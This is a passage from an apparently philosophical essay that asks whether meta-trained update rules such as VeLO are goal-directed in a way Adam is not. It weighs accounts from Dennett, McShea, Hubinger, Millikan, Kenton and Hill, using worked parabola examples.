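| Loss multiplied by a constant | Adam's formula cancels the constant; learned rules have no such guarantee | Adam's design |
| Start from a partly trained model | Adam recovers on the parabola; VeLO often recovers only in part | Probably learning |
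| Tasks like those in meta-training | Gradient-only networks reach a lower average loss than tuned Adam | Learning |

The differences that look most like evidence of a goal come from the inputs. One way to check this is to give a hand-designed rule the loss as well. A backtracking line search, which is much older than deep learning, computes the loss at a proposed new point before moving there, and halves the step if the loss would rise. With α = 0.1 and h = 25, gradient descent goes from x = 1 to −1.5, and the loss rises from 12.5 to 28.1. The line search rejects that step and tries half of it, which leads to x = −0.25 and a loss of 0.78. If it also tries steps in the opposite direction, it comes down the parabola even when someone reverses the gradients. (It does have one advantage over VeLO, which gets the loss only after it has moved.)

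Reaching a lower loss doesn't make an update rule more directed at low loss, just as a fast torpedo isn't more directed at its target than a slow one. So a lower loss shouldn't count as a better pass, and counting it as one isn't a good reason to reject the second line of the argument. The ranking would also depend on the tasks, since VeLO was far ahead of Adam on the 83 small tasks and far behind on the MLCommons speed scores.

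The second line is provisional for VeLO, because nobody has tested it with reversed gradients or a jumping minimum. If VeLO passed the reversed-gradient test, it would do better than Adam. The argument would still hold with the line search in place of Adam, because it requires only an untrained rule.

### Accepting minimal goals for both

Dennett takes the intentional stance even towards a thermostat, so he would have little reason not to take it towards Adam. On this response, the argument is sound and its conclusion is harmless, because Adam and the learned rule both have the goal of low loss only in a thin sense that carries few of the expectations we have about a person's goals. For example, we don't expect a thermostat to find another way to warm the room when the heater breaks, as a person might.

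However, another minimal goal may fit Adam better than low loss does. On the three-step cycle of Reddi and colleagues, Adam with a short memory moves steadily to the worst point it can reach, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it aimed at low loss. Its behavior there and on ordinary tasks does fit the goal of moving against recent gradients, after dividing them by their recent size. If so little is required for something to count as a goal, the one that fits Adam best is hardly more than its formula.

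A follower of Dennett can reply, rightly it seems, that treating a rule as aiming at low loss predicts its behavior well enough on most tasks, and that this is all the intentional stance requires. But the same aim can then be attributed to Adam, which was never meta-trained, so the attribution doesn't help us find out what meta-training did.

### Direction from outside the rule

McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, proposed that thermostats, torpedoes, food-seeking organisms and developing embryos are organized in the same way, with an entity moving within a larger structure. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, call the larger structure a field and argue that the direction always comes from it. A sea turtle can find the beach where it hatched because the earth's magnetic field surrounds it wherever it starts or drifts. The turtle's brain is essential,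 but without the field the turtle would have nothing to steer by. Dung beetles use the light of the Milky Way to roll their dung away from the pile in a straight line, and they became disoriented when researchers fitted them with head shields that blocked their view of the sky.

A loss gradient is a natural example of a field. Babcock and McShea distinguish three levels: the field, the entity inside it, and the mechanism inside the entity. In training, these would be the gradient at every possible setting of the parameters, the parameters themselves, and the update rule. On the parabola ½x², the gradient is 10 at x = 10 and −3 at x = −3, so its sign shows which direction leads to the minimum from any start. In the replay experiment, using saved gradients cuts the run off from the field, like the shields on the beetles, and the run no longer finds the minimum from a new start.

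On Babcock and McShea's account, the training run is goal-directed, but neither Adam nor the learned rule supplies the direction. This explains why Adam passes as well as the learned rule, since both work in the same field. Babcock and McShea also accept a ball in a bowl as minimally goal-directed, so the resemblance between momentum and a marble would not count against their account.

However, the rule determines what happens in the field. If a programmer changes the minus sign in gradient descent to a plus, x climbs the parabola it used to descend. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection with the worm *C. elegans*. Some harmful bacteria smell like food to the worm, so it approaches them, but after a bad experience it avoids the same smell, even though the bacteria have not changed.

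Babcock and McShea grant that a field is not sufficient for guidance, since the Milky Way does not guide most of the things inside it. For optimizers, this concession weakens their account considerably, because the gradient carries information about which way is down, but the update rule determines whether the parameters move that way. Adam moves downhill because Kingma and Ba wrote a minus sign into its update. The networks of Andrychowicz and colleagues began with random weights and had no reliable tendency to go downhill until meta-training produced one.

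It is also unclear whether the gradient is a field at all. Babcock and McShea require a field to be physical and to contain the entity it guides. Their definition is otherwise broad enough to include the Arctic mosquito population, which surrounds caribou and drives them towards places with fewer mosquitoes. But a computer calculates the gradient only at the current parameters, so when x is 3, nothing in the machine corresponds to the gradient at x = 10. The stored data and the model's code are physical and determine the gradient everywhere, but they don't contain the parameters in the way a magnetic field contains a turtle.

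### Requiring a search inside the system

Other writers reject the first line of the argument and require a particular kind of process inside the system. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it.

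Daniel Filan's example of a bottle cap shows that something can look like an optimizer, judged by its effects, without being one. The cap keeps water in a bottle through tilting and shaking that would otherwise spill it. People optimized the cap, but it doesn't optimize anything itself, because it considers no alternatives. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example without a designer, of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. It points out that a method like that of Orseau and colleagues, which looks only at what a system actually does, could mistake such a rock for an agent.

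Adam fails the search requirement because it calculates one update from one formula, without alternatives or a loss to compare them by. The gradient-only networks probably fail too. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found momentum, clipping and schedules in them but no search, although they don't claim to understand how all the parts of the networks work together. VeLO receives the loss only for steps it has already taken. To search, it would have to estimate the loss for several possible updates before choosing one, and nobody has shown that it does this.

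A whole training run, by contrast, searches through parameter settings, and the program contains the loss function that scores them. Hubinger and colleagues call gradient descent an optimizer in this sense. Meta-training also searches, through the possible weights of an update rule. So in a learned optimizer, the process that made the rule and the run that uses it both meet the requirement, but the rule itself does not. The line search meets it in a few lines of code that propose steps and compare their losses, so a search doesn't require learning.

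The main objection is that two systems can behave identically although only one of them searches. Suppose a program looks for the change d that gives the lowest value of

gd + d²/(2α)

Gradient descent's step is the d that minimizes gd + d²/(2α), where g is the slope of the loss and α is the learning rate. The first term is the change in loss that the slope predicts, and the second is a penalty for long steps. With g = 10 and α = 0.1, the value is −3.75 at d = −0.5, −5 at d = −1 and 0 at d = −2. A program that tries enough candidate steps will settle on −1. Gradient descent gets the same answer by multiplying −0.1 by 10, because the lowest point is always at d = −αg. The two programs would train every model in the same way, but only the one that searches would count as an optimizer.

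A defender of the requirement can reply that the programs respond differently when someone changes the score. The searching program will find the best step under the new score, while the multiplying program needs a new formula. This reply is fair, and it suggests that how a system would change matters, not the search itself.

Hill and colleagues object more generally to requiring any one mechanism for goal-directedness. Biologists are still investigating whether birds build nests by following simple rules or by using memory and learning. If philosophers decide in advance that only one of these can be goal-directed, they settle by definition a question that needs research. Tugby raises a related problem for the proposal that goal-directed systems contain a representation of their goal, since it is hard to see how very simple systems could literally have one.

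### Looking at the rule's history

In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright suggested that behaviour is directed at a goal if it tends to bring the goal about and occurs because it has that tendency. Ruth Millikan's 1984 account of functions also depends on history. On her account, a thing's proper function is what its ancestors did that explains why copies of them still exist. Reaching an egg is the function of sperm, even though most never do, because earlier sperm that reached one are the reason sperm exist today.

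This account handles failure well, which the tests of behaviour did not. The one-number rule φ = 0.357 diverges on the parabola with h = 6, but its function is still low loss, because meta-training produced that value through its effect on the loss. VeLO's bad results beyond 200,000 steps are likewise failures under conditions unlike those in its meta-training.

Adam's history gives it a function too. Kingma and Ba chose its formula because they expected it to train models well, and Wright allowed for human design as well as natural selection. Adam also fits Millikan's account in a way that VeLO doesn't, because for a decade people copied it from one project to the next after it had worked for them. But they copied it for several reasons, including that it needed little tuning and gave good results on new data, so its history doesn't single out low training loss as its function. VeLO's history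 gives it a more precise function, because the final training loss was the only score in its meta-training.

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning does not. In supervised learning, a system learns to give a better output for each input. In reinforcement learning, its outputs affect its later inputs, and training rewards it for using those effects to do well over a whole episode.

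The rule of Huang and colleagues doesn't meet this standard at first, when it learns to copy an expert's updates through supervised learning, but it does later, when it learns from the loss. VeLO meets the standard because its team trained models to completion with each changed version of the rule, so the score included every effect of an early update on later gradients. Adam doesn't meet it, since no training process shaped it.

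The networks of Andrychowicz and colleagues are a borderline case. When the researchers estimated how the score depended on the network's weights, they treated the gradients as fixed, although different updates would have led to different gradients later. This saved computing second derivatives, but it left out the effect of outputs on later inputs. Take the one-number rule with φ = 1.5 on the parabola with h = 1:

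1. From x = 1, the first gradient is 1 and x moves to −0.5.
2. The second gradient is −0.5 and x moves to 0.25.
3. With the gradients fixed at 1 and −0.5, raising φ to 1.6 seems to move the end point to 0.2, which is closer to the minimum.
4. In a real run with φ = 1.6, the first step goes further past the minimum, to −0.6, and the run ends at 0.36.

So following the shortcut makes the final loss worse. Andrychowicz and colleagues added up the losses at all steps, which in this example gives the right direction but only half of the true effect.

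The main objection is the same whatever the details of the history. Suppose someone mistypes a learning rate of 0.3 as 0.357. Gradient descent with this setting will behave exactly like the meta-trained rule on every loss, but only the meta-trained rule has that number because it led to low loss. Rosenblueth and Wiener would say that this difference doesn't matter. Tugby explains that theorists in their tradition treat goal-directedness as a property that a system has here and now, whatever its designer wanted. Their example is a weapon that turns out to be organized to kill innocent people, though its designer didn't intend this. Once someone knows that the learning rate is 0.357, its history adds nothing to predictions of what the rule will do. Without that number, the history is a good guide to what the rule will probably do, because meta-training for low loss tends to produce rules that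 lower the loss.

### Would the rule change if its updates had different effects?

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A policy is the way a system turns observations into actions.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and ice makes the mouse slip in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3. Now someone changes the ice so that the mouse slips three-quarters of the time, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. Trying to go left now works better, so a mouse that wants the cheese will switch.

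Further changes to the setup show why the mouse adapts. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it should stop adapting to the ice, which would show that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. If its choice no longer affects anything, it should stop adapting altogether. Kenton and colleagues turn these checks into an algorithm that uses experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals behind them.

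The mouse has to be able to learn about the change, so frozen systems usually fail. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent on this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about a frozen policy from reinforcement learning, which generally fails alone but passes together with its training.

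The one-number update rule shows how this works. Suppose that every update now moves x twice as far as the rule specifies, or in the opposite direction. The table gives the number by which each step multiplies x on the steeper of its two training parabolas (h = 3):

| Effect of an update | Frozen rule, φ = 0.357 | After new meta-training |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −0.07 | −0.07 (φ = 0.357) |
| Twice as large | −1.14 (diverges) | −0.07 (φ = 0.179) |
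| Reversed | 2.07 (diverges) | −0.07 (φ = −0.357) |

The frozen rule keeps its number and the loss grows. If the researchers run meta-training again in the changed world, it finds a number that works as well as the old one did before the change. If updates have no effect, every φ gets the same score, so the scores give no basis for choosing a new one.

The same conclusion applies to Adam, because although its step sizes vary during a run, the formula that produces them doesn't change when updates start having the opposite effect. Adam and its users together do adapt, since the users would notice the loss rising and change the settings. They could also leave this to a program that tries many step sizes, including negative ones. For a rule with one adjustable number, meta-training and tuning the learning rate are the same procedure.

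Meta-training can still adapt an update rule to a wider range of changes than tuning can. Suppose updates have their normal effect for the first 100 steps and the opposite effect after that. A program that can only choose one step size for Adam won't find one that works well both before and after the change. Meta-training could produce a network that reverses its updates after step 100, since some learned networks already contain a schedule that runs without any gradient. But meta-training doesn't make the network any more adaptable once it is frozen.

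VeLO is harder to classify because it receives the loss as well as the gradients. If it corrected for reversed gradients during a run, one could say either that its policy had adapted or that the policy had always included a rule for reversing updates when the loss rises. Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem in their mouse example by letting the mouse learn only from earlier trials, but a recurrent network like VeLO does not separate learning from acting so clearly.

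Researchers could run the experiment with meta-training on fairly little compute if they used Celo2, which takes only a few GPU-hours to meta-train. Repeating VeLO's meta-training would take a great deal of compute. For Celo2, reversing the effect of updates would be a better test than doubling it, since the user already sets the step size.

This test partly answers Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that scores for goal-directedness depend on a model the researcher has assumed, because Kenton and colleagues get the model from experiments. But the researcher still chooses the variables, and the algorithm is guaranteed to give the right answer only if agents respond optimally to every change. The one-number rule did so because its best value is easy to calculate, but meta-training a large network doesn't guarantee optimal responses.

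The definition may count too many things as agents. The rock in the pipe isn't an agent, but if a plumber chose it, the rock and the plumber together would pass, since the plumber would have picked a larger rock for a wider pipe. It would be odd to credit the rock for this. Kenton and colleagues accept this consequence and consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. For update rules, this means most of the credit for adapting belongs to meta-training, or in Adam's case to its designers and users.

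### What would count as a mistake by Adam?

Hill and colleagues think the distinguishing feature of goal-directed activity is that it can go wrong. Blood clotting, for example, can happen too early, too late, in the wrong place or not at all. They are writing about living things, but their account of how mistakes happen also fits optimizers well.

Blood platelets respond to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that an injury usually exposes. They cannot detect the injury itself, only this kind of signal, which Hill and colleagues call a marker. If platelets meet the same sequence on a fatty deposit in an artery, they start a clot where there is no wound, and the clot may block the artery. The purpose of clotting is still to stop bleeding, even when the marker appears without an injury.

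The gradient from a random batch indicates the direction of lower loss, but not reliably. On the parabola with h = 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives the gradient the wrong sign 16% of the time at a distance of 1 from the minimum and 46% of the time at a distance of 0.1. When the sign is wrong, gradient descent steps uphill. Adam can also keep moving in the old direction for a few steps after the gradients reverse, and on the three-step cycle it goes to the wrong end.

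These cases are mistakes only if Adam failed to meet some standard. That standard can't be Adam's own formula, because Adam follows it in every case. If a hardware fault changed an update, that would be an error in running Adam. The error that Reddi and colleagues found in the proof that Adam converges was Kingma and Ba's mistake rather than Adam's.

Hill and colleagues judge what counts as a mistake for an organism by how well it does in its environment. A high loss is neither good nor bad for Adam, so the standard has to come from the people who use it, and they may want different things. If they care about results on new data, a step that lowers the training loss further may be a mistake.

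A learned rule's meta-objective provides a more definite standard for judging its updates, so a temporary rise in the loss can be a mistake for the gradient-only network but not for VeLO. However, the meta-objective shaped the rule during meta-training, and the frozen rule doesn't use it to check its updates.

Hill and colleagues use the zebra finch as an example of an animal with an internal standard of correctness. A young finch practises its father's song thousands of times, and dopamine-releasing cells in its brain are more active when an attempt comes closer to that song. Adam has nothing comparable. It doesn't detect that a step was bad, and it can recover from one only because the next gradient is different.

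VeLO could at least apply such a standard, since it keeps running minimums of the loss and could compare each new loss with them. The replay test with saved gradients and live losses would show whether it can correct a bad step from the loss alone. Passing would put VeLO ahead of Adam but not ahead of every hand-written rule, because the line search also rejects its own bad steps.
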